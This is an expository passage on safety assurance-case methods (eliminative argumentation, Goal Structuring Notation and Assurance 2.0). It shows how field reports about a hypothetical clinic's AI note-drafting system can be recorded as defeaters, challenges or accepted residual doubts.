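Goodenough and colleagues summarise a map as *i*|*n*, read as "*i* out of *n*", where *n* is the number of defeaters identified and *i* is the number eliminated. Only the defeaters nearest the ends of the branches count, because each one higher up has been broken down into the more specific doubts below it. The keypad map has eight defeaters, of which six count. Four of those six are eliminated, so the result is 4|6. Before any field report, the clinic's map has seven defeaters, of which five count. Three of those five are eliminated, so the result is 3|5.

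Goodenough and colleagues follow Cohen in calling this number a "Baconian probability", but it isn't a probability in the ordinary sense. Their 2012 report shows the difference with a program made of four blocks of code. The claim is that no block contains an error that shows up every time the block runs. Suppose each block has one chance in a thousand of containing such an error. Before any testing, the ordinary probability that the program has none is 0.999⁴, or about 0.996. One successful test that runs three of the blocks raises this to 0.999 and moves the Baconian probability from 0|4 to 3|4.

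The probability hardly changes because the program was very likely fine to begin with, but the count changes a lot because it measures how much people have checked. A count of 0|4 means that nobody has eliminated any of the four doubts yet, not that the claim is false. A count of 2|4 can't be shortened to 1|2, because that would show one open doubt instead of two.

If a decision needs a probability, the author can put it in the claim. Graydon reproduces an example in which the claim is that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses, with 99% statistical certainty, and one defeater is "unless at least one failure occurs in 4,603 random tests". The number is 4,603 because a system that fails once in 1,000 uses has only about a 1% chance (0.999⁴⁶⁰³) of passing that many tests. The count of eliminated defeaters then describes how well people have defended a claim about probability.

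### What one report does to the count

Suppose the nurse's remark is the first report to reach the clinic. The officer adds it as an open defeater, and 3|5 becomes 3|6.

The officer might instead split the remark by possible cause. Clinicians may sign notes unread because appointments overrun, because they are tired, or because they trust the software. The split is sensible because each cause would need a different remedy, but it adds three open defeaters, making the count 3|8. As percentages, the three counts are 60%, 50% and 38%, although the clinic's software, staff and single remark are the same in the last two versions.

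The effect reverses if the clinic can show that clinicians now read every note. The first version then goes from 3|6 to 4|6 and the second from 3|8 to 6|8. The same improvement eliminates one doubt or three, depending on how the officer wrote them down. Anyone whose work is judged by this number also has a reason to leave reports out, because a clinic that never reads its complaints stays at 3|5.

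Goodenough and colleagues recognized much of this. In their program example, an author can list one doubt for each block of code or one for each path through the program, so the same test can give either 3|4 or 1|2. They answer that nobody should compare counts from differently built arguments. What matters to them is the doubts that remain, and both lists leave exactly one.

This works for the clinic after it has solved the evening problem, since 4|6 and 6|8 leave the same two doubts open. It works less well before then, because the nurse's remark leaves three doubts open in one version and five in the other. A reviewer has to read the five doubts to find out that three of them come from one remark.

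Counting the same doubt twice causes a similar problem when authors combine the counts of several claims. Goodenough and colleagues say that a doubt which appears under two subclaims should count only once in the total. Suppose one subclaim stands at 2|4 and another at 3|5, and the step that combines them has one open doubt of its own. If the subclaims share no doubts, the total is 5|10. If all four doubts of the first also appear under the second, the total is 3|6. A report that affects several parts of a case therefore needs a label that identifies it wherever it appears.

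Graydon's more basic criticism is that counting eliminated doubts ignores differences in their importance. Cohen meant *i*|*n* as a rank. He arranged the tests in a fixed order of importance and made each one include all the tests before it, so a theory that passes the fourth test has always survived more than a theory that passes only the third. Goodenough and colleagues dropped both conditions and simply count the doubts eliminated. In Graydon's example, ruling out that the testers used the wrong version of the software raises the count by the same amount as ruling out that a random memory error corrupted the test report while somebody was typing it.

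Graydon quotes the method's developers as replying that weights are not essential, because an honest author wouldn't pad the list with trivial doubts. But two honest analysts can divide the same worry differently, as the program example shows. Graydon found no published study of whether the count helps people more than it misleads them, and recommends that people who use the count rename it and state plainly that nobody has validated it. This criticism doesn't apply to the list of doubts itself. Graydon had earlier helped devise a method that records doubts and the reasons for accepting them without counting anything.

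The number is probably safest to use for tracking progress within a single map whose wording stays fixed. It is a poor basis for comparing two clinics, or one clinic before and after it starts to collect reports. It is also a poor input to further calculation. One proposal that Graydon reviews converts the numbers of eliminated and remaining doubts into the two parameters of a probability distribution, so splitting a report would directly change the calculated confidence.

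Goodenough and Weinstock have since helped to develop a scale in words. Diemert and colleagues rate confidence that a doubt is resolved as unknown, low, moderate or high, as part of a plan for adding evidence over time. The author has to explain each rating. For example, code inspection and unit tests together justify moderate confidence that a sorting routine has no defects, because neither can prove it. A formal proof would raise the rating to high. Splitting the nurse's remark into three wouldn't by itself change such a rating, though the rating still depends on the author's judgement.

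### What BlackBerry QNX found

The fullest industrial account of the method comes from BlackBerry QNX, which makes an operating system certified for cars and other safety-critical products. In *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation*, Hobbs (2019) reports that the company wrote six assurance cases for this product between 2010 and 2016. It wrote each argument twice, once in Goal Structuring Notation for the auditors and once as a Bayesian network to convince its own safety engineers. All six cases satisfied the auditors. Graydon and Holloway found neither a counterexample to this Bayesian technique nor experimental evidence for it.

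For the 2018 certification, the company added defeaters to the diagrams and asked its engineers to argue that the system was unsafe. They found more than twenty problems that the earlier cases had missed, some in the product and some in the company's procedures.

One concerned a rule that programmers must publish the results of an automatic code check whenever they submit a change for review. In earlier years the safety team had asked whether programmers followed the rule. The programmers said yes, and an audit of randomly chosen reviews supported their answer. In 2018 the team asked whether anyone could think of a time when somebody had not followed it. Some programmers then said that when a reviewer sent code back for changes, the results for the new version did not always appear. This had bothered them for some time but had never seemed serious enough to report.

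The engineers also could not eliminate the doubt that the bulletin telling customers about safety-related bugs might go out late. They investigated and found that it sometimes did, and the company now tracks its timeliness every quarter. In a third case, the engineers could not show that the faults they injected into the system during testing resembled the random errors that occur in real use, so the company began to make the tests more realistic.

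The programmers' worry about code checks was effectively a field report. They did the work every day, already knew about the gap, and mentioned it when somebody asked for exceptions. A clinic could likewise ask nurses "when have you seen a note go out unread?" as well as waiting for them to complain.

The search created work. The company fixed the trivial problems at once, but others required slower changes, and it sent thirteen formal requests to its certification body, TÜV Rheinland. In each request, the company admitted that it did not yet meet some paragraph of the standard and set out a plan to fix this. The engineers also had to answer many doubts that proved unfounded, since Hobbs says they eliminated most of those they raised. But the company no longer needed its second, Bayesian version of the argument, which Hobbs calls a significant reduction in work. Hobbs gives no hours or costs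 for the work added or saved.

This is an employee's account of one company, without a comparison group. Another careful review of the product might have found some of the problems regardless of method, and Hobbs concedes that ordinary audits could have found all the examples he describes. But six earlier cases had missed them, and in the example of the code checks it is easy to see how the new question revealed the problem. This is good evidence that asking for doubts can reveal problems people already partly know about, but it doesn't show how often this happens elsewhere or whether it makes products safer.

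Millet, Diemert and colleagues also used the method in a case for the equipment that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. The case has 509 nodes, and they call it medium-sized. In a case that big, an officer who receives a complaint may need time to find where it belongs.

### No list of doubts is complete

The main objection to eliminative argumentation is that it can eliminate only the doubts somebody has thought of. A count of 5|5 means "total confidence" in the method's terms, but a lazy author can reach it by eliminating five easy doubts and looking for no more. Diemert and colleagues acknowledge that listing doubts merely replaces the question of whether the subclaims fully support the claim with the question "Have all doubts been identified?"

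Goodenough and colleagues report that most newcomers find this disturbing. They reply that every safety case is open to revision when new information appears, and that people always decide at some point that they have considered enough. Their method makes that decision visible, so a reviewer can question it. This is a fair defence against the charge that the method is worse than its rivals, because an ordinary safety case can also leave out a hazard, and it may not show whether anyone looked for reasons the argument might fail. But the reply doesn't show when a list is long enough.

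Diemert and colleagues suggest that authors also argue for completeness. An author can add the defeater "unless there is an unidentified doubt that should have been considered", then answer it by describing the search: who took part, what experience they had and what systematic method they followed. Some doubt always remains, and they recommend telling the people who rely on the case about it.

Field reports can strengthen that answer because they come from people who did not write the argument. The clinic's authors had wondered whether the clinicians in the study were unusually careful, but a nurse was the one who pointed out that some notes might not be read at all. A report can also show that a familiar doubt deserves more attention. Goodenough notes that new counter-evidence may fit a defeater that is already open, in which case the argument need not change, or it may be a reason to reopen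 one that people thought they had eliminated. A clinic could count how many reports match a defeater already on its map. If most don't, the authors' search was probably too narrow. This use of the records is plausible, but nobody appears to have tested it.

Reports can't show that the list of doubts is complete, even if every new report matches a doubt already on it. Omissions are hard to notice, so if the software leaves out a symptom and the clinician signs the note without realizing it, the clinic may never receive a report.

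## How can Goal Structuring Notation carry a field report?

The clinic's safety officer can use eliminative argumentation to build a whole case out of doubts. But an officer who inherits a finished case is more likely to find it in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), the most widely used diagram notation for assurance cases. The officer then has to fit a complaint into a diagram drawn to support a claim. They can either discuss the complaint in a separate argument linked from the main diagram or draw it on the main diagram as a challenge.

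### The basic symbols

GSN began at the University of York in the early 1990s. The current rules are in SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), which users of the notation write and revise through the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British company. This is version 3, and the club still lists it as the latest on its web page *The Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) Standard*. There are six main symbols:

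| Symbol | Shape | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | How the goals below support the goal above |
| Solution | Circle | A reference to evidence |
| Context | Rounded box | Information that fixes what a claim means, such as a list of hazards |
| Assumption | Oval marked "A" | A statement the author deliberately leaves unsupported |
| Justification | Oval marked "J" | A reason for choosing a claim or strategy |

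A line with a solid arrowhead means "supported by", and a hollow arrowhead means "in the context of". A hollow diamond under a goal shows that nobody has developed the argument for it yet. In outline, the clinic's diagram might look like this:

- G1: The system is acceptably safe to use in the clinic.
  - G2: Clinicians catch clinically significant errors before signing.
    - S1 (strategy): Argue that few errors reach clinicians and that clinicians find the ones that do.
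      - G3: Drafts contain few significant errors.
        - Sn1 (solution): Accuracy test.
      - G4: Clinicians find nearly all the significant errors in drafts.
        - Sn2 (solution): Simulated review study.
        - A1 (assumption): Clinicians read drafts before signing them.

Each line in a GSN diagram means only that the author considers the support good enough. SCSC stresses that drawing an argument in GSN does not make it true.

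### A separate argument for confidence

*A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (Hawkins, Kelly, Graydon and colleagues, 2011) proposed splitting each safety case into two arguments. The safety argument contains only claims about the system and how people control its hazards. Reasons to trust that argument, such as who ran the tests and whether they tested the right version, go into the confidence argument.

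Authors had been mixing the two. If the only test for including something is whether it could bear on safety, almost everything qualifies. Hawkins and colleagues describe the results as rambling arguments that omit necessary parts and make weaknesses easy to overlook.

A small black square, called an assurance claim point, links the two arguments. It marks a place in the main diagram where the author asserts something that needs backing:

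- that the subclaims are enough to support the claim above them,
- that a piece of context, such as a hazard list, is the right one, or
- that the evidence is good enough for the claim.

An assurance deficit is a gap in knowledge that prevents complete confidence in one of these assertions. Hawkins and colleagues compare deficits to blind spots, because closing the gap may reveal support for the claim or evidence against it. In the confidence argument, the author gives reasons to believe the assertion, shows that they have looked for deficits, and explains why the remaining ones are acceptable. For each remaining deficit, the author has to show that significant counter-evidence is unlikely to exist or that the safety argument does not depend much on the point in question. An author who can show neither can change the design, restrict how people use the system, or find more evidence.

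In Report C, an observer saw the system mix up the speakers when an interpreter was present. This undermines the accuracy test, so the officer puts a square on the circle for that test and records the deficit: "We do not know how accurate drafts are when an interpreter is present." If the report had undercut the inference from the test instead, the square would go on the line between the circle and G3.

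The officer can't argue that counter-evidence is unlikely, since the observer has just supplied some. Even if few consultations involve an interpreter, the patients who need one still face the risk. The clinic has to test such consultations or stop using the system in them.

Confidence arguments can also depend on an absence of field reports. In an invented example about an insulin pump, Hawkins and colleagues consider whether patients might alter the pump so that it no longer matches its design document. They answer that patients are generally responsible and that there are no reports of tampering. A single credible report would refute the second claim. The absence of reports is weak evidence, as with the clean logs in the keypad case, but the pump also runs checks that would probably reveal an alteration.

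The case for separation rests mostly on reasoning that it makes the safety argument clearer. Hawkins and colleagues say their preliminary experience confirmed that the argument becomes clearer and smaller, as they expected, but they give no measurements.

### Operational claim points

A confidence argument written before launch can explain why the clinic's staff should read their drafts, but whether they keep reading them depends on what happens after launch. *A New Approach to Creating Clear Operational Safety Arguments* (Fenn, Hawkins and Nicholson, 2024) therefore added the operational claim point, which marks a place where the safety argument depends on how people use or maintain the system. It uses the same black square with a different label.

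In one example, an airliner's emergency chutes deploy when somebody opens a door, unless the crew has first switched the doors to manual. The design argument relies on the crew doing this after every normal flight. The operational argument is that they will, because they are trained in the procedure and rehearse it, and a second person checks it each time.

A single item, such as an insulin pump's hazard list, can need both kinds of argument. Fenn and colleagues ask for a confidence argument that the list was complete enough at the design stage, and an operational argument that people will identify new hazards that arise in use.

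The clinic could put an operational claim point on assumption A1, that clinicians read drafts before signing them. The operational argument might cite staff training, a limit on evening appointments, the software's record of how long each note stays open, and a channel for staff to report unread notes. Report A, the nurse's remark about busy evenings, would then be evidence against this argument, and the officer would know where to put it.

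*Practical Examples of a New Approach to Creating Clear Operational Safety Cases* (Fenn, Hawkins and Nicholson, 2025) applies the idea to a published safety case for CERN's Large Hadron Collider. In an imagined scenario, operators have to wait between experiments while a block that absorbs the beam cools, but monitoring shows that some experiments start too soon. New operators might not understand the danger, experienced ones might have grown complacent, or the original calculation of the cooling time might have been wrong. More training would help with the first two causes but not the third. The engineers instead let the block's measured temperature control when an experiment can start, so the safety argument no longer depends on operators waiting long enough. Fenn and colleagues stress that they don't suggest any of this happened at CERN. The scenario shows how a finding from use could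 lead to a design change, but it is not a trial with real reports.

### Challenges on the main diagram

Version 3 of the standard introduced a way to draw a doubt on the diagram. SCSC calls it the dialectic extension, after the practice of testing a view through argument and counter-argument. It adds a dashed arrow, which shows that one thing challenges another, and a cross, which shows that something is defeated. The arrow starts from an ordinary goal or solution and can point to any element or line, including another challenge.

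Earlier users of GSN had a "problem" symbol for similar purposes. SCSC's example is an in-service trial with several reported failures, which contradicted the engineers' predictions. SCSC now discourages the symbol and suggests a dialectic argument instead.

A challenge's meaning depends on whether it starts from a goal or a solution. Someone who draws an arrow from a solution asserts that the evidence, if valid, is enough for the challenge to succeed. An arrow from a goal presents a counterclaim, and the challenge is incomplete until someone supports that counterclaim with argument and evidence. An unchecked complaint usually justifies only a counterclaim, which the officer can mark with a hollow diamond until someone investigates.

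The arrow also has to point to the right place. SCSC warns that people often challenge sound evidence when the problem is what the author inferred from it. When several subgoals support a goal together, the inference depends on all of them, so the officer has to challenge the strategy rather than a single line, and add a strategy if the diagram has none.

Authors have some freedom over when to draw the cross. In SCSC's worked example, a challenge defeats its target as soon as somebody draws it, and the target recovers only if a counter-challenge succeeds. SCSC also allows people to consider the challenge before deciding whether it defeats the target. The second convention suits complaints better, because under the first, every unchecked complaint would defeat a safety claim. A clinic should record which convention it follows, since a reviewer can't tell from the diagram.

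There is also no fixed rule for how far a defeat spreads. In one of SCSC's examples, a goal has three supporting goals and counter-evidence defeats one of them. The author judges that the other two still support the goal, though less strongly. In another, a challenge defeats the strategy supporting a goal. The author still considers the goal true, but it now has no support and needs a new argument. SCSC calls these matters of expert judgement and recommends recording the reasons in the text that accompanies the diagram. Software doesn't necessarily help with the decision. In the GSN drawing tool that the manual page *Dialectic Extension* describes, the person who writes the diagram marks each defeated element.

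The standard's terms for these doubts are also inconsistent. Its advice for reviewers uses "rebuttal" for evidence against a claim and "undercutting" for a doubt about the reasoning. Its example of a rebuttal is an incident report showing that a failure has happened when the case claims it never has. However, in the guidance on the dialectic extension, a challenge from a goal "rebuts" and a challenge from a solution "undercuts", whatever the target. The same incident report becomes an undercutting challenge if it is drawn as a solution with an arrow to the claim. SCSC acknowledges the conflict and promises to resolve it in the next version. Until then, a clinic should explain which meaning it uses. The meaning in the advice for reviewers matches the rest of the literature on defeaters.

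### Report B drawn both ways

In Report B, three patients found a discontinued drug listed as current. To draw this as a challenge, the officer adds a goal, CG1, that reads "Clinicians regularly sign notes that list a discontinued drug as current". A dashed arrow runs from CG1 to G2, the claim that clinicians catch significant errors. A circle below CG1 refers to the three reports.

To use a confidence argument instead, the officer puts a black square on the line between G2 and its strategy, S1, and labels it ACP1. A separate document contains the argument for having enough confidence in the step from S1's two subgoals to G2. One deficit listed in that document is "We do not know whether signed notes list discontinued drugs as current."

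In the first version, a reviewer who looks at G2 sees a specific objection to it. In the second, the reviewer sees a square that would look the same if no patient had complained, and has to open the other document to find out about the drug.

Suppose the officer then eliminates the doubt as before, with the old printouts and the pharmacist's check. In the first version, the officer adds these findings as a counter-challenge to CG1, then puts a cross on CG1 and on its arrow to G2, so both the complaint and the answer stay visible. In the second version, the officer cites the findings in the confidence argument to show that significant counter-evidence is unlikely, and the main diagram doesn't change.

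The difference matters more if the patients turn out to be right about a regular problem. On the main diagram, G2 gets a cross, and the officer has to decide whether G1 still holds without it. In the separate document, the confidence argument fails, but the main diagram doesn't show that G2 is false. The officer could then add a challenge, though SCSC admits that its guidance doesn't clearly explain how the new features in version 3 work together.

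Report B is therefore better recorded as a challenge, because it is a possible counterexample to a claim. A confidence argument suits gaps in what people know about the evidence or the reasoning. One complaint can lead to both a challenge and such a gap. The pharmacist's check rules out a regular problem but not an occasional slip, and the officer can explain in the confidence argument why the clinic accepts this deficit.

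*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) uses both forms in a worked example about an infusion pump. The engineers have a general worry that their hazard log may be incomplete. They answer it with a confidence argument about how they searched for hazards and an operational argument that users can report new ones. Experience with earlier pumps also shows that some patients are allergic to the materials, which the log doesn't mention. Hawkins draws that report as counter-evidence to the log. The engineers update the log and add a claim that they have dealt with the risk of allergic reactions.

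If the engineers in the example missed a hazard that people already knew about, they may have missed others, so the report also weakens the confidence argument that their search was rigorous. An officer who corrects the specific fault should also check whether a confidence argument elsewhere in the case relied on such faults being unlikely.

Hawkins lists five responses to a challenge: rebut it, change the system or the argument, add a confidence argument, add an operational argument, or arrange to monitor for the problem. A rebuttal is right only if the challenge is mistaken. If the challenge is valid, a change is right. A confidence argument answers an uncertainty, such as whether a document is up to date. Operational arguments and monitoring are for problems that could arise only once the system is in use. Hawkins has not yet tested the method on larger cases or with independent developers.

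### A way to join the two arguments

Hawkins and colleagues wanted to keep the confidence argument separate from the main argument. But Jarzębowicz and Wardziński (2015), in *Integrating Confidence and Assurance Arguments*, point out that assurance claim points make it harder to show reviewers both together. They instead attach an element called a "rationale" to each step of the main argument and put the confidence claims directly beneath it. The rationale resembles GSN's justification, but it has to explain why that step's premises support its claim in this context. Their software can show the main argument, the confidence argument or both.

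In one example, the claim is that a software function works correctly, and the evidence is a set of tests. The rationale has three confidence claims below it. Two address doubts about the reliability of the testing process and the strength of the test method. The third addresses the possibility that other tests or operating staff have reported errors that nobody has fixed. A clinic could do the same by adding to each rationale the claim that no relevant field report remains unanswered. Report B would immediately put that claim in doubt, and the doubt would appear beside the reasoning it affects.

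Jarzębowicz and Wardziński tried the method on an existing assurance case for an infusion pump, written at Kansas State University. The safety part of the case had more than 600 elements, including 96 claims. They planned for one person to review it and a second to verify the results. The reviewer recorded only doubts that seemed credible and still found 127.

The reviewer began with a list of five types of defeater but soon found it more efficient to search freely, because the types were too general to apply to specific claims. The doubts were also hard to sort, because a situation in which a claim fails looks like evidence against the claim, but closer analysis may show that the reasoning never covered that situation. Report B could be hard to sort for the same reason, since it contradicts G2 and may also expose a gap in S1.

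Jarzębowicz and Wardziński then built a more specific checklist of thirteen items from the doubts they found. About half of the doubts concerned the rules of inference, 44% the premises and 6% the context. The most common fault, at 17.3%, was a rule that didn't specify everything the premises had to show. These percentages may not apply to other cases, because the Kansas case was a draft that left out some evidence on purpose and seldom explained its inferences. The researchers resolved only some of the doubts and did not test whether reviewers understood the joined arguments better than separate ones.

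### Crowded diagrams and unread annexes

Drawing doubts takes up space, which is the most obvious practical objection to it. If each of the 127 doubts in the infusion pump case needed one extra box, a diagram of 600 elements would grow by about a fifth, not counting the answers. Hawkins accepts that leaving every challenge visible would quickly overwhelm readers and distract them from the main argument about risk.

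Hawkins replies that challenges should be taken off the main diagram but kept where readers can retrieve them. Deleting them would be a mistake, because the history of challenges and answers shows that the case's authors looked for problems and explains why the argument has its present form. SCSC suggests several ways to keep challenges off the main diagram, including software that hides detail, separate layers, a side argument or an archive of earlier versions. Defeater Cards also record the details of a doubt outside the diagram.

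But reviewers may not read a doubt recorded in a hidden layer or a separate confidence argument. A hurried reviewer may look at the main diagram, see a square beside every important line and assume that all is well. Hawkins and colleagues expected that separating the confidence argument would instead draw reviewers' attention to weakly supported parts. That could happen if reviewers open the confidence arguments, but the square doesn't help them find the weak ones because it looks the same whether the argument is strong or weak. None of these researchers measured how often reviewers read the hidden layers or confidence arguments.

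A sensible compromise is to hide only the challenges that somebody has answered. Open doubts and doubts the clinic has accepted would stay on the main diagram, where they are hard to miss. The diagram stays manageable as long as most doubts get an answer. If so many remain open that it becomes hard to read, that is important for the reviewer to know.

SCSC notes that challenges in a finished diagram may represent residual doubts that people have accepted, but GSN has a mark for defeat and none for acceptance. A dashed arrow to G2 looks the same whether the officer has weighed the complaint and accepted the risk or has not yet read it. The officer has to record the decision and the reasons in the accompanying text, whereas Assurance 2.0 makes explicit acceptance of residual doubts part of the method.

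## How does Assurance 2.0 settle or accept a doubt?

Assurance 2.0 has rules for how far a doubt spreads through an argument and when people may accept the doubt. John Rushby of the research institute SRI International developed the method with Robin Bloomfield of the company Adelard and City St George's, University of London. They wanted to make assurance cases more rigorous, so that weak points would be easier to find.

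### Indefeasible confidence

The standard for a case comes from epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, call confidence in a claim indefeasible when people have dealt with every known doubt and no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. Some doubts always remain, but the standard can still be met if people have examined them and consciously accepted them. Confidence is no longer indefeasible when there may be undiscovered doubts, or when somebody knows of a doubt and has made no decision about it.

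A clinic that leaves complaints unread therefore falls short, even if every complaint turns out to be trivial. Having no way to receive complaints is worse, because the clinic then has little reason to believe it would learn of an important doubt.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, judge a case from four perspectives:

- Logical soundness: does each step hold, and do the steps connect the evidence to the top claim?
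- Probability: how strongly should people believe the claims of a sound case?
- Defeaters: have people searched hard for reasons why the argument may be wrong?
- Residual doubts: are the doubts that people have accepted small enough?

Soundness is the main test. Every step should be deductive, which means that if the subclaims are true, the claim above them must be true. This often requires the author to add a sideclaim that states the conditions under which the step works.

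In the clinic's case, the simulated review study directly supports a claim about what the researchers measured, that *clinicians in the study found nearly all the planted errors*. The author then infers a claim that is more useful to the case, that *clinicians at the clinic find nearly all the significant errors in their drafts*. This inference needs the sideclaim that clinicians read drafts at work as carefully as they did in the study.

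The sideclaim is especially important because the clinic uses AI. In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) warn that it may be infeasible to find reasons in a machine-learning system's design for believing that it behaves as claimed. They mention the alternative of using the system where it needs little or no trust. The clinic does this by having clinicians correct the drafts, so its argument depends on how well they read them.

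### How a doubt spreads

*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) marks each claim as true, false or unsupported. A claim is true if all its subclaims and any sideclaim are true. Otherwise it is unsupported, even if one of the subclaims is false. If clinicians turn out to miss most of the errors in their drafts, for example, the clinic's claim that few errors get into signed notes becomes unsupported. The claim may still be true, because the drafts may contain hardly any errors.

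Defeaters affect these statuses as follows:

| Defeater | Status of the challenged claim |
|---|---|
| A bare doubt that nobody has investigated | Unsupported |
| A defeater that an investigation shows to be true | Unsupported |
| A defeater that an investigation shows to be false | As if the defeater were absent |
| A defeater that people accept as a residual doubt | As if the defeater were absent |
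| An exact defeater that is true | False |
| An exact defeater that is false | True |

A bare doubt can be as vague as "I think there is something wrong here". It can point at a claim, a piece of evidence, a step of reasoning or another defeater. If it points at evidence or a step, it affects the claim directly above. Every claim that depends on that one then becomes unsupported too, up to the top claim, so one remark from a nurse is enough to make the case "open".

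Whoever investigates the doubt records the findings in a subcase, a small argument beneath the defeater with its own claims and evidence. Even if the findings justify the doubt, the challenged claim is still only unsupported, as it was before the investigation, because a justified doubt may not disprove the claim. Readers therefore have to check the defeater's status to find out whether somebody still needs to investigate, or whether the argument or the system needs to change.

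An exact defeater is the direct negation of the claim or defeater it points at, so proving one disproves the other. Software can't easily tell whether one sentence in ordinary language negates another, so the person who adds the defeater has to mark it as exact. People who prefer eliminative argumentation can attach the exact defeater "the system is unsafe" to the top claim and then try to refute that defeater.

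A defeater can also challenge another defeater. It should raise a separate concern about the other's evidence or reasoning, because otherwise two people could assert "A" and "not A" forever. Bloomfield and colleagues write that a sound second-level defeater refutes the defeater it challenges, but under their rules this happens only if the second-level defeater is exact. An ordinary second-level defeater makes the first-level defeater unsupported, which still leaves the original claim unsupported. Only an exact defeater or counter-evidence, such as a failed test, can make a claim false.

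In the worked example, an electrician has installed a light, and the argument that it works is that the bulb, switch and wiring are all in order. A defeater to this argument is that any of the three could soon fail. An exact defeater to that objection is that the bulb is a long-lasting LED, which removes one reason for it. Nobody has dealt with the switch or the wiring, so the top claim stays unsupported until the case also covers future failures.

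### Report A at two levels

To follow Report A through these rules, suppose that it is the only doubt in the clinic's case. The officer's first investigation adds a subcase, and a clinician then challenges it:

- Claim: clinicians at the clinic find nearly all the significant errors in their drafts.
  - First-level defeater, against the step from the simulated study: clinicians sign notes unread on busy evenings.
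    - Evidence: in one week, clinicians signed 40 of 100 evening notes within ten seconds.
      - Second-level defeater: they had already read those drafts on their tablets.

The statuses change as the investigation goes on:

| Stage | First-level defeater | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| The officer records the nurse's remark | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| The officer finds the 40 quick signatures and judges that they confirm it | True | Unsupported |
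| A clinician says that colleagues read drafts on tablets | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| Tablet records confirm this for the 40 notes | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| Records from all devices show that clinicians read every evening note | False | True |

An officer might easily stop at the fourth stage, but finding a flaw in the evidence for a complaint only turns the complaint back into an open doubt. The tablet records explain the quick signatures, so the log is no longer evidence that the nurse was right. But nobody has shown that the nurse was wrong, since clinicians may have left some of the other 60 notes open without reading them.

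At the fifth stage, the officer adds an exact defeater, "clinicians do not sign notes unread on busy evenings", and puts the new records beneath it. If the records are good enough evidence, the nurse's doubt is false and the claim is true again. The nurse's refuted defeater is then "retired", but it can stay in the case as a comment for later readers. Bloomfield and Rushby admit that a full refutation can be tedious, so they also let people mark a defeater as addressed and explain why.

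If the tablet records had shown nothing, the nurse's doubt would have remained true. The clinic would then have had to change the argument or the way it works, or consider whether it could accept the doubt.

Bloomfield and colleagues expect defeaters to be active only briefly, while people write or review a case. A clinic receives reports for as long as it uses the system, so its case could be open much of the time. An open case means only that the argument is unfinished, so the clinic needs a separate rule for whether to keep using the system in the meantime.

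### Accepting a residual doubt

Accepting a doubt has the same effect on the claim as refuting it, so a careless acceptance can make a weak case look finished. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore require people to show that the risk is below a threshold for concern. The risk depends on how likely they are to be wrong in treating the doubt as minor, and on the worst that could happen if they are. There are four classes:

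- Significant: one such doubt is above the threshold, so people have to eliminate it or reduce the risk.
- Minor: one such doubt is below the threshold, but many together could exceed it. Ten might be acceptable, but not 100.
- Manageable: a group of minor doubts is small enough in number and combined severity to stay below the threshold.
- Negligible: even many similar doubts together stay below the threshold.

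A finished case may contain only manageable and negligible doubts. Their combined total matters for complaints because each one may look minor by itself. For example, an officer may accept 30 wrong entries one at a time without ever considering whether 30 is too many.

Bloomfield and Rushby don't expect exact figures. For now, they suggest "best-efforts expert review", since the experts only have to establish that the risk is well below the threshold. But they rule out accepting a doubt about whether the subclaims justify the claim above them. People have to investigate and eliminate any doubt of that kind.

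Report A seems to be a doubt of this sort, since it challenges the inference from the study to ordinary work. The clinic's earlier reasons for accepting it, such as the small number of evening notes, would probably not be enough under Assurance 2.0. The clinic could first fix most of the problem, then consider whether it can accept the smaller doubt that a clinician may occasionally sign a note unread.

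The developers rate each remaining doubt and give reasons for accepting it, and the assessors decide whether those reasons are good enough. Bloomfield and Rushby want assessors to finish with a "sentencing statement" that explains their decision about the system, how they explored doubts and what evidence could have proved the claim wrong. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* suggests that reviewers reduce bias by rating the residual risk before they read the developer's rating. In a clinic, the safety officer could propose accepting a doubt, and somebody who didn't write the case could decide.

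*Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends recording a doubt's severity, the reasons for including or dismissing it, and the assumptions behind that judgement, so that people can reassess it if circumstances change. The clinic might write this entry for the doubt that remained after the pharmacist's check:

- Doubt: clinicians occasionally sign a note that lists a discontinued drug as current.
- Origin: Report B, from three patients who turned out to have old printouts.
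- Likelihood: the pharmacist found no such error in 200 notes, so the rate is probably below 1.5%.
- Worst consequence: another doctor relies on the note and prescribes a drug that interacts dangerously with one the patient really takes.
- Decision: do not accept yet. The clinic signs about 1,000 notes a week, and 1.5% of them would be 15.
- Next step: check 3,000 notes. If none has the error, the rate is probably below 0.1%, or one note a week.
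- Reopen if: the clinic changes its software or its source of medication lists.

"None in 200" sounds reassuring until the officer works out how many notes a week could still be wrong.

### Can one report support a likelihood?

The entry includes a likelihood only because a pharmacist checked 200 notes. The three patients' complaints could not have provided one, even if they had been right, because a complaint does not show how often a problem occurs.

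Collecting more reports doesn't fully solve this, because the clinic hears only about errors that somebody noticed. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a similar problem from the Second World War, when the US Army Air Force was deciding where to add armour to its planes. Returning planes had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage but only 1.11 in the engine. The statistician Abraham Wald advised putting the armour where there were no holes, because planes with heavy engine damage had not come back. Likewise, the errors patients complain about most may not be the most common.

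A single report can still change how likely the clinic thinks it is that a problem exists at all. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend judging evidence by whether it discriminates between a claim and its opposite. One measure, from the wartime codebreaker I. J. Good, is

log [ *P*(*E* | *C*) / *P*(*E* | not *C*) ]

where *E* is the evidence and *C* is the claim. They propose it for the evidence that developers offer in a case, but an officer could apply the same idea to a complaint.

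Suppose the officer thinks a nurse would have had a 60% chance of mentioning unread notes by now if clinicians regularly signed notes without reading them, and a 5% chance if they didn't. The remark is 12 times as likely if the problem is real as if it isn't. If the officer put the chance of a real problem at 10% before the remark, it should now be about 57%. If the nurse would have complained in either case, the ratio is 1 and the remark should not change the officer's estimate.

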